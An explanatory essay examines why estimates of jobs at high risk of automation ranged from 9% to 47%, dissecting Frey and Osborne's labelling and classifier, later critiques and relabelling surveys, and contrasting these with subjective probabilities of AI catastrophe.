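# Why estimates of automation risk ranged from 9% to 47%, and what this teaches about estimating the risk of AI catastrophe

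## What the two kinds of estimate measure

Automation risk is the chance that machines become able to do work that people now do for pay. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), the source of the most discussed national figure, estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of "computerisation", meaning automation by computer-controlled equipment.

Other teams soon produced lower estimates. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, put the US share at 9%. PwC's *Will robots steal our jobs?* (2017) put it at 38%. *Automation, skills use and training* (Nedelkoska and Quintini, 2018), another OECD paper, found an average of 14% across 32 countries, and OECD (2019) later gave that figure a horizon of 15 to 20 years.

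All four figures, including the later teams', go back to one exercise in which Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers marked 70 occupations as automatable or not. Of the 138 million US jobs in Frey and Osborne's data, 47% is about 65 million and 9% is about 12 million.

| Study | Share at high risk | Country | Unit | Data on work | Threshold | Stated horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
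| Frey and Osborne | 47% | US | Occupation | O*NET | 70% | Unspecified, "perhaps a decade or two" |
| PwC | 38% | US | Job | PIAAC | 70% | Early 2030s |
| Nedelkoska and Quintini | 14% | Average of 32 countries | Job | PIAAC | 70% | 15 to 20 years |
| Arntz and colleagues | 9% | US | Job | PIAAC | 70% | None of their own |

The 14% covers many countries rather than the US alone, and their individual figures range from 6% in Norway to 34% in the Slovak Republic, according to OECD (2019). Arntz and colleagues report 9% both for the US and as the average of the 21 countries they studied. They attribute the gap between 9% and 47% to scoring individual jobs instead of whole occupations. PwC's analysts, who repeated the Arntz calculation before building their own model, attributed most of the gap to the statistical method Arntz and colleagues used.

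### Two records of what people do at work

O*NET is the US Department of Labor's online database of occupations. Labour market analysts first filled it in, and surveys of workers and occupational experts have kept it up to date since. The 2010 edition, which Frey and Osborne used, covers 903 occupations. Each has free-text descriptions of its own tasks and ratings on a set of scales that is the same for every occupation. The manual dexterity scale, for example, runs from screwing in a light bulb, through packing oranges into crates at speed, to open-heart surgery. The experts in Frey and Osborne's study read the task descriptions, while the statistical model used nine of the ratings.

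Frey and Osborne acknowledged that O*NET was not designed to measure whether a machine could do a job. They noted that economists had earlier used it to rank occupations by how easily firms could move them abroad, and that some of those rankings implausibly put lawyers and judges among the most movable and data entry keyers among the least.

PIAAC, the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, asks individual workers what they do in their own jobs, and also records their education, pay and type of employer. Two bookkeepers in the same country can therefore describe their work quite differently, and a model that uses their answers can give them different scores, whereas O*NET has one entry for all bookkeepers. PIAAC is less detailed about occupations. The version that Arntz and colleagues used recorded only broad occupational groups, so they could not match each worker to a single one of Frey and Osborne's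 702 occupation scores. Nedelkoska and Quintini used a finer classification.

### Feasibility, exposure, adoption and job loss

Newspaper readers mostly saw these numbers presented as forecasts of unemployment. In the *Fortune* article *Robots Could Steal 40% of U.S. Jobs by 2030*, Jenkins (2017) wrote that nearly 40% of US jobs "could soon be given to robots". PwC had estimated that 38% of jobs were at potential high risk of automation by the early 2030s, but had warned that economic, legal and regulatory obstacles might prevent some of that automation. At least four different quantities have been conflated between the two versions.

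Frey and Osborne asked their experts about technical feasibility, which is whether a machine could do the work at all. The experts judged whether state-of-the-art equipment, given enough data, could perform the tasks of an occupation, and answered yes only if they thought it could perform all of them. The question did not cover wages, prices or laws. "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", Frey and Osborne wrote in their section on limitations.

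Exposure is a looser idea than replacement. It is how much technology could do or speed up a job's tasks, whether or not anyone uses the technology. A worker can keep a highly exposed job and get more done in the same hours. For example, Signal49 Research's *Automation Technologies and Canada's Labour Market* matched descriptions of Canadian occupations' tasks with US patents from 2005 to 2025, and gave data entry clerks a score of 62.7 and elevator mechanics 59.7. Neither score is the share of workers who will lose their jobs. The OECD's second category is also closer to exposure than to replacement. It covers the 32% of jobs that score between 50% and 70%, which the OECD expects to change substantially. The term is not used consistently, though. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, described their own 47% as a measure of how exposed existing jobs were.

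Adoption of automation depends on money, law and politics as well as engineering. Frey and Osborne give the example of William Lee, who invented a knitting machine in 1589 and sought a patent in London. Elizabeth I refused because she feared the machine would put hand-knitters out of work. PwC's analysts observed that British firms often had little reason to risk investing in untested robots, because wages were subdued and workers were readily available from the rest of the EU. Arntz and colleagues cite a 2015 survey of German firms in which only 18% were familiar with "Industrie 4.0", the government's programme for digitalising industry, and 4% had started a project of this kind or were about to.

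Adoption doesn't have to put anyone out of work, either. Workers can spend their time on the tasks the machine doesn't do, lower prices can raise demand for the product, and new occupations can appear. PwC's analysts cited an earlier estimate that about 6% of UK jobs in 2013 were of a kind that didn't exist in 1990. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) reports that employment grew across OECD countries between 2012 and 2019, despite the estimate that 14% of jobs were at high risk. Osborne and Frey themselves draw a parallel with farming, which employed over 40% of the workforce in 1900 and employs less than 2% now. Most of those farm jobs disappeared, but the change took most of a century and didn't cause mass unemployment.

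Like journalists, the OECD treated one of these quantities as another. In the body of its 2019 report it warned that its figures covered only potential job destruction and left out the jobs that technology creates, but in the foreword its Secretary-General wrote that automation could make 14% of today's jobs "disappear" within two decades. Reassuring coverage also confused the quantities. For example, the title of IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018) treats a lower feasibility score as a smaller loss of jobs.

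The date also became more definite as others repeated it. Frey and Osborne had written of "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Arntz and colleagues summarised this as the next 10 to 20 years, PwC's analysts made it the early 2030s, and the *Fortune* headline made it 2030. Osborne and Frey later protested that their study "wasn't even a prediction" and did not address pace. That is not quite accurate, because in 2013 they had also suggested reading their probability scale as "a rough timeline", on which computers would replace workers in the high-scoring occupations relatively soon.

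### A share of jobs and the probability of one event

Estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe look like the same sort of number as estimates of automation risk. They usually concern either extinction (the death of all humans) or existential catastrophe, which also includes humanity permanently losing its potential or control over its future. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 5% for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The highest of these estimates is about thirteen times the lowest, compared with about five times for the automation studies, although the tournament and the survey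 did not use identical questions.

Estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe are subjective probabilities. A subjective probability is a person's degree of confidence that something will happen, on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlike a frequency, such as the share of houses that burn down in a year, it doesn't require counting many similar cases, which don't exist for AI catastrophe. Textbooks give it meaning through bets. Someone whose probability for an event is 5% should regard $5 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. This doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect. Readers can then judge the estimate only by the forecaster's reasoning and, if the forecaster has one, a record on other questions.

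An automation headline is built differently. Let each occupation (or job) *i* have a score *p*ᵢ and contain *n*ᵢ workers, with *n*ᵢ equal to 1 when the unit is a single job. Then

share at high risk = (sum of *n*ᵢ over all *i* with *p*ᵢ ≥ 0.7) ÷ (sum of all *n*ᵢ).

The scores are probabilities, but the headline figure is the share of workers whose jobs score above a cutoff. If a country had 100 jobs that all scored 0.6, below the cutoff, its headline figure would be 0%, even though anyone who believed the scores would expect about 60 of those jobs to prove automatable. So 47% is not the probability that something happens to the US labour market, or the chance that a typical American's job disappears. A 5% estimate of extinction is a probability, not the share of people who would die or of researchers who expect extinction.

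The two kinds of estimate also differ in how well they can be checked. If machines turn out to be able to do 30% of the jobs in question, Frey and Osborne were partly right, and economists can measure by how much. A catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and a century without one would be compatible with forecasts of both 0.38% and 5%, so it would be very weak evidence of which forecaster had judged better.

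An estimate of AI catastrophe is therefore more like one of the occupation scores behind the 47% than the 47% itself. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks a probability of 98%. That is the probability that the occupation is truly automatable, and they wrote that the answer would be known only when someone had automated it, "at some indeterminate point in the future". Adding up 702 such scores cancels some of their errors, but one model and one set of 70 labels produced them all, so an error in either would push many scores the same way. An estimate of AI catastrophe concerns a single outcome, so its errors can't cancel even partly in this way.

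The comparison is worthwhile because both kinds of estimate rely on expert opinion about technology that largely did not yet exist. The question to the automation panel referred to state-of-the-art equipment, but the panel also allowed for ways of simplifying tasks that no firm had yet tried. Frey and Osborne conceded that they had to "speculate about technology that is in only the early stages of development", with no historical data on its effects. To show how wrong such judgements can be, they cited Marvin Minsky's claim in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away.

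Several teams studying automation used the same judgements and reached different estimates, so researchers can trace how much of the gap came from the judgements and how much from the way each team used them. They can also compare the results with years of employment data. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such shared set of judgements, and no outcomes to check against.

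## How Frey and Osborne reached 47 per cent

Frey and Osborne had no historical data from which to estimate what machines could do. They wrote that the ideal experiment would take two identical economies with no outside trade and give the new machines to only one. Instead, they drew on earlier rankings of which jobs could be offshored. Some economists, such as Alan Blinder, had read the O*NET descriptions and scored each occupation by judgement, while others had calculated a ranking from the numerical ratings. Frey and Osborne saw drawbacks in both methods, since researchers who score by judgement can unknowingly bias the results towards their own beliefs, and a calculated ranking is only as good as the ratings behind it. Frey and Osborne therefore combined the two, judging 70 occupations by hand and then using a statistical model and nine ratings to extend those judgements to 702.

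Their working paper came out in September 2013. The journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* published a peer-reviewed version three years later, which many papers cite as Frey and Osborne (2017).

### Labelling 70 occupations

To label the 70 occupations, Frey and Osborne drew on a workshop at Oxford University's engineering department that examined what kinds of task machines could do. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read each occupation's O*NET description and task list, then labelled the occupation 1 if they thought it automatable and 0 if not.

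The labellers answered the same question about every job: "Can the tasks of this job be sufficiently specified ...". "Sufficiently specified" meant described precisely enough for a machine to carry out the work. The labellers had to assume that large datasets about the work existed, whether or not anyone had collected them. The question concerned the best machines of the time and contained no future date.

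The labellers gave an occupation a 0 if it included even one task that machines couldn't do, unless they thought firms could change the work to suit the machine. Kiva Systems, a robotics company that Amazon bought in 2012, had solved the problem of steering robots through warehouses by putting bar-code stickers on the floor, and Frey and Osborne thought other firms could find similar solutions.

Frey and Osborne labelled only the 70 occupations they felt most confident about, marking 37 as automatable (1) and 33 as not automatable (0). The automatable ones included cashiers, taxi drivers, loan officers, paralegals and dishwashers. The others included surgeons, clergy, plumbers, economists, and maids and housekeeping cleaners.

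Frey and Osborne did not state how many people labelled the occupations. Brandes and Wattenhofer (2016), in *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box*, wrote that there were 70 machine-learning experts, but 70 is the number of occupations labelled. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, described the labellers as a small group of economists and machine-learning researchers. In the acknowledgements of their 2013 paper, Frey and Osborne thank fifteen people for their suggestions, including the economist Claudia Goldin and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but do not say who did the labelling.

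Frey and Osborne's accounts of the procedure also differ. In 2013 they described "eyeballing" an occupation's tasks and description and giving the whole occupation one label, but in their 2018 article they recalled asking the experts whether each task was automatable. The 2013 appendix lists only the occupation labels, so nobody can check which tasks led to each label. *The future(s) of unpaid work*, a study that asked experts similar questions about housework, points out that Frey and Osborne spent more than three pages on their algorithm and described the labelling only in passing.

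### Three bottlenecks and nine ratings

The labellers worked from text, but the statistical model needed numbers, and Frey and Osborne had to choose which of O*NET's many ratings to give it. Their choice followed from a strong assumption. They held that machines could already do almost any task, given enough data, unless the task ran into one of a few "engineering bottlenecks". They expressed this as a formula for an economy's output *Q*:

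*Q* = (*L*ₛ + *C*)^(1−β) × *L*ₙₛ^β

Here *L*ₛ is labour in tasks that machines can do, *C* is computer capital, *L*ₙₛ is labour in tasks that the bottlenecks keep machines from doing, and β, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of *L*ₙₛ. Because the formula adds *L*ₛ and *C*, a unit of computer capital can replace a unit of *L*ₛ. Frey and Osborne did not use the formula to calculate the 47%, but it explains why all nine ratings measure obstacles to automation.

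Frey and Osborne took the bottlenecks from the research literature and the workshop. One was perception and manipulation. Robots had trouble identifying objects in a cluttered space and handling irregularly shaped ones, so a private home was harder for them than a warehouse. Frey and Osborne measured this bottleneck with O*NET's ratings of finger and manual dexterity, and of how often a job requires working in cramped spaces and awkward positions.

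Frey and Osborne used originality and knowledge of the fine arts to measure creative intelligence. They thought the hard part of automating it was stating what people value in a picture or a joke clearly enough to put it into code, not getting a program to produce something new, since software was already drawing pictures and composing music.

The remaining four ratings stood for social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others. As evidence that social intelligence was hard to automate, Frey and Osborne noted that chat programs up to 2013 had failed to convince the judges of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which programs try to pass as human in a typed conversation.

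The nine ratings don't measure long training, expert knowledge or responsibility for other people's safety, except to the extent that these correlate with the qualities rated. A job that requires a lot of these but little originality or persuasion can therefore look easy to automate. Nuclear power reactor operators, an occupation nobody had labelled, scored 95%.

### The classifier

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort cases into categories. Frey and Osborne fitted theirs to the 70 labelled occupations, each with nine ratings and a label of 1 or 0. For any other occupation, the classifier gives a probability that the label would be 1.

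It does this by way of a hidden quantity, *f*, which Frey and Osborne describe as a continuous measure of automatability. A standard formula, the logistic function, turns *f* into a probability:

*P*(label = 1) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*f*))

When *f* is 0 the probability is 50%. When *f* is 2.75 it is 94%, and when *f* is −2.75 it is 6%.

The simplest way to get *f* is a logit model, also called logistic regression. It multiplies each rating by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

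*f* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉

The weights are the ones that best fit the labels, and they are the same for every job. One extra point of originality therefore changes *f* by the same amount and in the same direction for a lawyer as for a roofer. If originality protected a job only when the job also involved a lot of persuasion, a logit of this form could not represent that.

A Gaussian process has no such fixed weights. Its starting assumption is that occupations with similar ratings have similar values of *f*, and a function of the distance between them defines "similar". The version that Frey and Osborne settled on, the exponentiated quadratic, has the standard form

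κ(*x*, *x*′) = *s*² exp(−*d*² ÷ 2ℓ²)

where *d* is the distance between two occupations' sets of ratings, ℓ sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance, and *s* sets how widely *f* can vary. Two occupations with identical ratings get the maximum similarity, and two very different ones get a similarity close to zero.

Frey and Osborne then give the best estimate of *f* for a new occupation *x*\* as

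*m* = *K*(*x*\*, *X*) *K*(*X*, *X*)⁻¹ *y*

The first term lists how similar the new occupation is to each of the 70. The middle term adjusts for similarity among the 70 themselves, so that several nearly identical clerical occupations don't count as independent pieces of evidence. The last term holds the labels. Brandes and Wattenhofer explain more simply that the score depends on an occupation's distance from the labelled ones. The formula would be exact if the labels were direct measurements of *f*, but they are yes-or-no judgements. Frey and Osborne therefore used an approximation called expectation propagation, which in effect replaces each label with an estimated value of *f* and then applies the same weighting.

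This method can fit curves and combinations that a logit misses. It gives an occupation unlike any of the 70 labelled ones an *f* near 0, and so a score near 50%. A middling score can therefore mean either that the most similar labelled occupations have conflicting labels or that no labelled occupation is similar, and the published list of scores does not show which.

### From 702 scores to one percentage

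O*NET divides occupations slightly more finely than the US Bureau of Labor Statistics does in its employment figures. It separates accountants from auditors, for instance, so Frey and Osborne averaged the ratings of such pairs. They dropped occupations without O*NET ratings, which held 4.6 million jobs, about 3% of the total. The classifier scored all 702 remaining occupations, including the 70 with labels. The scores run from 0.28% for recreational therapists to 99% for telemarketers.

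Finally, Frey and Osborne classed occupations scoring above 0.7 as high risk, those below 0.3 as low risk and the rest as medium risk, and added up the number of people working in each group in 2010. The high-risk group accounted for 47% of employment, the medium group 19% and the low-risk group 33%. The appendix lists 320 occupations at 0.70 or more, the lowest being eligibility interviewers for government programmes, at 0.70. Light truck drivers and maids scored 0.69, so a slightly lower cutoff would have included them.

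Only 32 of those 320 occupations had a label. The classifier alone put the other 288, including retail salespersons, secretaries and general office clerks, in the high-risk group. The accuracy of the 47% figure therefore depends largely on whether the nine ratings capture the similarities between occupations that matter for automation.

The average ratings in the three groups give some idea of how the classifier separated them:

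| Bottleneck | O*NET rating | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity | 36 | 39 | 40 |
| | Manual dexterity | 22 | 34 | 36 |
| | Cramped work space | 19 | 37 | 31 |
| Creative intelligence | Originality | 51 | 35 | 32 |
| | Fine arts | 12 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness | 51 | 41 | 37 |
| | Negotiation | 44 | 33 | 30 |
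| | Persuasion | 48 | 35 | 32 |
| | Assisting and caring for others | 48 | 41 | 34 |

All the creative and social ratings fall as risk rises, as the theory of bottlenecks implies, but high-risk occupations need more dexterity on average than low-risk ones. Frey and Osborne concluded from the medium-risk group's figures that manipulation problems were what limited automation in those occupations, but the high-risk group's dexterity ratings are at least as high. The averages don't prove that dexterity didn't matter, because they don't hold the other ratings constant. Managers and teachers, who rarely need nimble fingers, would lower the low-risk averages. Still, high-risk jobs seem to differ from low-risk ones mainly in involving less creative and social work.

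Some individual scores are odd. Human resources managers got 0.55% but compensation and benefits managers got 96%, and computer programmers got 48% but developers of software applications got 4%. Brandes and Wattenhofer checked the scores by spreading each occupation's score over its tasks, assuming that tasks O*NET lists as related should have similar probabilities. They then removed one occupation at a time and estimated its score from related tasks in other occupations. For more than half of the occupations, the estimate was within 20 percentage points of the original score. The score for compensation and benefits managers fell from 96% to 9.1%, which they thought more plausible. Because the check started from Frey and Osborne's own scores, it can reveal inconsistencies among those scores but cannot show whether they are right overall.

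### What the validation tested

Frey and Osborne tested their classifier before using it. They picked 35 of the 70 labelled occupations at random, fitted the model to those, and had it predict the labels of the other 35. They repeated this a hundred times with different random halves and averaged the results.

They measured success by the AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 than to a randomly chosen one labelled 0, when both come from the half that the model has not seen. A perfect classifier gets 1, and a random one gets 0.5. The exponentiated quadratic model got 0.894, so it ranked about 89 pairs in 100 correctly. A second Gaussian process model got 0.893, and the logit got 0.827.

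An AUC of 0.894 from only 35 examples is a real finding. The labellers had read descriptions of tasks and the model had only nine numbers for each occupation, yet its predictions matched their labels well. If the labels had been arbitrary, the AUC would have been close to 0.5. Frey and Osborne likewise wrote that their judgements were "systematically and consistently related" to the O*NET ratings.

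But the test measures how well the model predicts the researchers' own labels, and does not show whether those labels are correct. If the researchers had reversed every label, so that surgeons counted as automatable and data entry keyers did not, the model would have predicted the reversed labels just as well, with the same AUC of 0.894, because it treats the two labels symmetrically. Every score *p* would have become 1 − *p*, and the high-risk share would have been the 33% of employment that Frey and Osborne put at low risk. A more plausible mistake that the labellers shared, such as too much optimism about self-driving vehicles, would pass the test in the same way.

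Frey and Osborne also took the result to mean that their findings were robust to the choice of the 70 occupations. But the hundred random halves all came from the same 70, which were the occupations the labellers were most confident about. Clear cases are easier to predict than doubtful ones, so the model probably does worse on the other 632, which have no labels to check its predictions against.

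Walsh, who later asked other experts to relabel the same 70 occupations, reported how well the finished classifier matched the original labels. Of the occupations it classed as at risk, 94% were labelled 1. It included 81% of all those labelled 1 and excluded 94% of those labelled 0. The published scores give the same figures at the 70% cutoff, where the classifier and the labels disagree on nine occupations. Seven were labelled 1 but scored below 0.7: surveyors, judicial law clerks, cost estimators, market research analysts, motorboat operators, bus drivers and light truck drivers. Hunters and trappers (0.77) and waiters and waitresses (0.94) were labelled 0 but scored above 0.7. Walsh added that there was no "gold standard", meaning a list of occupations actually at risk. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) also calls the classifier's accuracy unclear.

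### Waiters and Eatsa

The labellers and the model disagreed most sharply about waiters. The labellers were confident enough about waiters to include them among the 70 occupations, and marked them as not automatable. The classifier was trained on that label but still gave waiters a 94% probability of automation, because their nine ratings resembled those of occupations labelled automatable.

Frey and Osborne treated their labels as "noisy measurements" of the truth and wanted the algorithm to correct mistaken ones. In 2018 they gave waiters as an example of such a correction and wrote that the algorithm "was proven right", because Eatsa, a restaurant chain with no waiters, had opened in 2016.

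Eatsa opened in San Francisco in 2015. *Automated, but Not Antisocial* (2015), a post from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, described how customers ordered and paid for a quinoa bowl on a phone or tablet and collected it from a cubbyhole that displayed their name, while five or six cooks worked out of sight. The post predicted that the model would spread to cafés, fast-food outlets and table-service restaurants within a few years.

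Instead, in 2017 the chain closed five of its seven restaurants, in New York, Washington and Berkeley, as Restaurant Business reported in *High-tech Eatsa closes majority of its units*. A spokeswoman said that the challenge had been "more about getting the food product right". Most of the restaurants had therefore closed before Osborne and Frey cited the chain in April 2018. The last two closed as well, and in July 2019 the company renamed itself Brightloom and turned to selling its ordering and pick-up technology to other restaurants, according to Axios' *Eatsa partners with Starbucks, rebrands as Brightloom* (2019). David Friedberg, whose investment company helped create Eatsa, told AFN in *Eatsa is dead; long live Brightloom!* (2019) that by late 2017 more than half the staff were finding premises, fitting out restaurants and hiring workers for them, while other chains kept asking to license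 the technology. By 2019 Pizza Hut was trying out a Brightloom pick-up system.

Eatsa's closures don't show that the algorithm was wrong about waiters. The technology worked well enough for other chains to want it, and a business can fail because of its menu or rent. But Eatsa's opening was weak evidence that the algorithm was right. Eatsa had removed the waiter's work by redesigning the meal, and it still kept a "concierge" to answer questions. It was also a place for a quick lunch, much closer to a fast-food counter than to table service, and Frey and Osborne list counter attendants (96%) and fast-food workers (92%) separately from waiters.

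Frey and Osborne treated the model's disagreement with the label for waiters as a correction, but in the validation such a disagreement counted as an error and lowered the AUC. A table in their slides lists waiters, labelled 0 and scored 0.94, alongside judicial law clerks, labelled 1 and scored 0.41. If the model was right about waiters, it may also have been right about law clerks. It may also have been wrong about both. Only evidence from outside the labels and the model could settle that, and the only such evidence they offered in 2018 was Eatsa.

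### What the authors said they were not claiming

Frey and Osborne listed what their estimate left out. They had not considered future wages, the price of machines or labour shortages, although they expected wages to rise relative to the price of capital in the long run, making automation more profitable. They made no predictions about legislation or public resistance. California and Nevada were still changing their laws to allow driverless cars, and the British government had scrapped a £12.7 billion project for electronic patient records after doctors resisted it. They also did not predict how long the engineering bottlenecks would last. Each score concerned the automation of a whole occupation, so it did not capture machines that take over some tasks and free the worker for others. The estimate also excluded new occupations, because it covered only the mix of jobs that existed in 2010.

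Other passages in the paper are hard to reconcile with this. In the conclusions, Frey and Osborne describe the 47% as jobs they expect machines could take over "relatively soon, perhaps over the next decade or two". They write that most transport and logistics workers and the bulk of office support staff are "likely to be substituted by computer capital" in a first wave of automation, before a "technological plateau". And although they avoid predictions about the bottlenecks elsewhere, they call the problems of perception and manipulation "unlikely to be fully resolved in the next decade or two".

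The timescale of a decade or two does not come from the calculation. The question to the labellers was about existing equipment, and the formulas have no variable for time. A score of 90% is the model's estimated probability that an occupation can be automated, not a measure of how soon it will be. Frey and Osborne got their sequence of waves by reading the probability scale as a rough timeline, with middling scores taken to mean later automation. But an occupation can get a middling score merely because it resembles none of the labelled ones.

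Later researchers often described the labelling question as if it had included the time horizon. Walsh reported that the labellers had classified each occupation as at risk "in the next two decades" or not. *Occupational mobility and automation*, which used the scores to simulate how displaced workers would move between occupations, likewise says the experts judged what machines could do within two decades. *When automation hits jobs*, a study of entrepreneurship, treats the scores as the risk that machines displace workers over the next 10 to 20 years.

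Frey and Osborne have not always kept to the cautious reading either. In 2018 they said the study "wasn't even a prediction", but Frey has also called it "the most methodologically solid prediction out there", in an interview with the New Statesman. In 2015 they worked with the BBC on a web tool called "Will a robot take your job?", which let people look up their own occupation's score from the 2013 study, according to Oxford University's submission to the REF, the UK's assessment of university research.

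## Who decides that a job can be automated

All the estimates from 9% to 47% are based on the same 70 labels, and Frey and Osborne's validation could not show whether those labels were right. A label is a measurement that can depend on who does the labelling, how the question is worded, what the labellers may assume and which cases they leave out. Other researchers have since criticised the 70 labels in detail and asked other people to label the same occupations. Similar problems have turned up in newer labels of what language models can do.

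### Accountants and big data

Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, re-examined the task lists that the labellers had used. Their main example was accountants and auditors, an occupation the labellers had marked 1, meaning automatable. Its 17 O*NET tasks include interviewing workers, discussing regulatory matters with company officials and checking whether employees understand the organisation's objectives. Another task is to develop new record-keeping systems, so accountants do some of the automating themselves. Under the labelling rule, an occupation with even one task that machines could not do should have been marked 0, unless a firm could simplify the work. Coelli and Borland found it "difficult to see" how the group had agreed on a 1, and suspected that the labellers did not know the occupation well.

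Language models can now read and interpret accounts, so the label looks less strange than it did in 2019. But the question was about the equipment available in 2013, so the label may have been wrong then even if later technology makes it true.

The labellers also had to assume, under the wording of the question, that big data was available. Coelli and Borland objected that collecting information is a large part of many jobs. The labellers marked 13 managerial, professional and technical occupations as automatable, including tax examiners, claims adjusters and market research analysts. Twelve of the 13 score average or higher on O*NET's scales for "getting information". If a claims adjuster has to inspect a damaged house to collect data on the damage, a labeller who assumes the data are already available leaves out that part of the job. Osborne and Frey repeated the condition in their 2018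 article but gave no argument for it.

Frey and Osborne also didn't explain how the group turned several opinions into one label. The appendix would show a 1 both for an occupation that everyone agreed was automatable and for one that split the group six to four. In *From Occupations to Tasks*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had five experts vote on each of about 13,200 task descriptions, and a label needed more than three votes to win. The experts could also choose a middle label for tasks that machines could partly do with a person involved. Half of the 5,060 tasks from O*NET got that label, 32% got "fully automatable" and 19% "unlikely". Using a classifier trained on these labels, Xu and colleagues put 25.1% of O*NET's occupations at substantial risk. That is a share of occupations, while the 47% is a share of workers, so the two aren't directly comparable. Xu and colleagues don't explain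 how they handled votes that split three to two, but another team could repeat their procedure.

Frey and Osborne's labellers had to mark each occupation as either automatable or not, and they kept only the 70 occupations they were confident about. Coelli and Borland sorted these 70 into routine work, which follows explicit rules, and non-routine work, a division economists commonly use. The labellers had marked 19 of the 20 routine occupations as automatable (plumbers were the exception) and 18 of the 50 non-routine ones. Economists could have predicted most of the routine labels without a workshop. Because the labellers left out the occupations they were unsure about, the model also received no information about their doubts.

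Coelli and Borland also suspected that the labellers, as specialists, tended to expect their own field to have large effects. Their evidence was indirect and included research on how surgeons judge their own treatments.

Frey and Osborne published the fullest defence of their method in April 2018, before Coelli and Borland's paper came out, and were answering other critics. They argued that the only reasonable way to compare their model with the OECD's was to test how well each predicted labels it had not been trained on. That is a fair way to choose between two models that share the same labels, but it can't show whether the label for accountants was right. They conceded that "algorithms are only as good as the data we feed them", but they meant data on differences between workers in the same occupation. Frey was still arguing with the OECD about those differences when the New Statesman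 interviewed him in 2020.

### A bottleneck that goes with higher risk

Frey and Osborne argued that jobs requiring perception and manipulation were harder to automate, yet their high-risk occupations needed more dexterity on average than their low-risk ones. Coelli and Borland tried to find out whether the labels or the algorithm had caused this mismatch. They measured how each of the nine O*NET ratings varied with the label among the 70 labelled occupations, and then with the predicted probability across 698 occupations.

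| O*NET rating | Gap between occupations labelled automatable and the rest | Change as predicted probability goes from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finger dexterity | −0.07 | +0.27 |
| Manual dexterity | +0.26 | +1.07 |
| Cramped work space | −0.02 | +0.42 |
| Originality | −1.00 | −1.60 |
| Social perceptiveness | −0.91 | −1.24 |

The figures are points on O*NET's scales. The average labelled occupation scores 1.8 for manual dexterity, so a rise of 1.07 is large. Among the 70 labelled occupations, the three perception and manipulation ratings had no detectable relation to the label. Across all occupations, higher scores on these ratings went with higher predicted risk, whereas a bottleneck to automation should lower it. The four ratings left out of the table, all creative or social, followed the same pattern as originality.

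Coelli and Borland think the likely explanation is that the ratings are correlated. Occupations that need nimble hands tend to need less originality and persuasion, and the model had learned from the labels that low originality and persuasion mean high risk. To test whether the Gaussian process caused the pattern, they fitted an ordinary logit to the same 70 labels and used it to predict risk for the other occupations. Predicted risk still rose with manual dexterity, though less steeply, and had little relation to the other two ratings. They concluded that the problem probably lay in the labels. They also wrote that Frey and Osborne had noticed the pattern but had not pursued it.

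Another of their results weakens this conclusion. When they put all nine ratings into one logit, manual dexterity and cramped work space lowered the chance of an automatable label, as expected from the theory of bottlenecks, but finger dexterity and negotiation raised it. Coelli and Borland acknowledged that estimates from 70 cases and nine overlapping ratings are shaky. Still, the labellers marked maids, plumbers and hairdressers as not automatable, and sewing machine operators and dishwashers as automatable, so they may well have treated awkward physical work as an obstacle when they compared otherwise similar occupations. If so, the overlap between the ratings would be enough to explain the final scores.

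Coelli and Borland were also unsure whether Frey and Osborne's model could represent a bottleneck. A true bottleneck is enough on its own to prevent a job from being automated, however routine the rest of the work.

### The same 70 occupations, three other groups

In January and February 2017, Walsh, a computer scientist at UNSW Sydney, asked three groups of people which of the 70 occupations they thought were at risk of automation in the next two decades. The robotics experts were authors at a leading robotics conference and fellows of a professional society for robotics. The AI experts were authors at two leading AI conferences. The non-experts were readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, who followed a link from an article there. Each question listed ten occupations, with links to descriptions of the work.

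| Who labelled | People | Mean number at risk, of 70 | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 101 | 29.0 | 29 | 10.1 |
| AI experts | 200 | 31.1 | 33 | 10.8 |
| Non-experts | 473 | 36.5 | 37 | 10.9 |
| Frey and Osborne's group | Not stated | 37 | | |

The two groups of experts did not differ significantly in how many occupations they marked as automatable. The non-experts marked significantly more than either group, and their median count in 2017 exactly matched the number in Frey and Osborne's 2013 labels, which came from specialists.

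Walsh attributed the gap to differences in how soon people expected machines to match human workers in general. He asked when there would be an even chance that a computer could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2065 for the robotics experts, 2061 for the AI experts and 2039 for the non-experts. Respondents who gave later dates tended to mark fewer occupations as at risk of automation.

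The comparison with 2013 isn't exact, because Frey and Osborne's group judged existing equipment, while Walsh's respondents judged the next two decades. Twenty more years of progress should have raised the experts' counts, so this difference can't explain why they were lower. The non-experts may have had Frey and Osborne's study in mind, since the article that sent them to the survey discussed it and a poker program's recent victory over top players.

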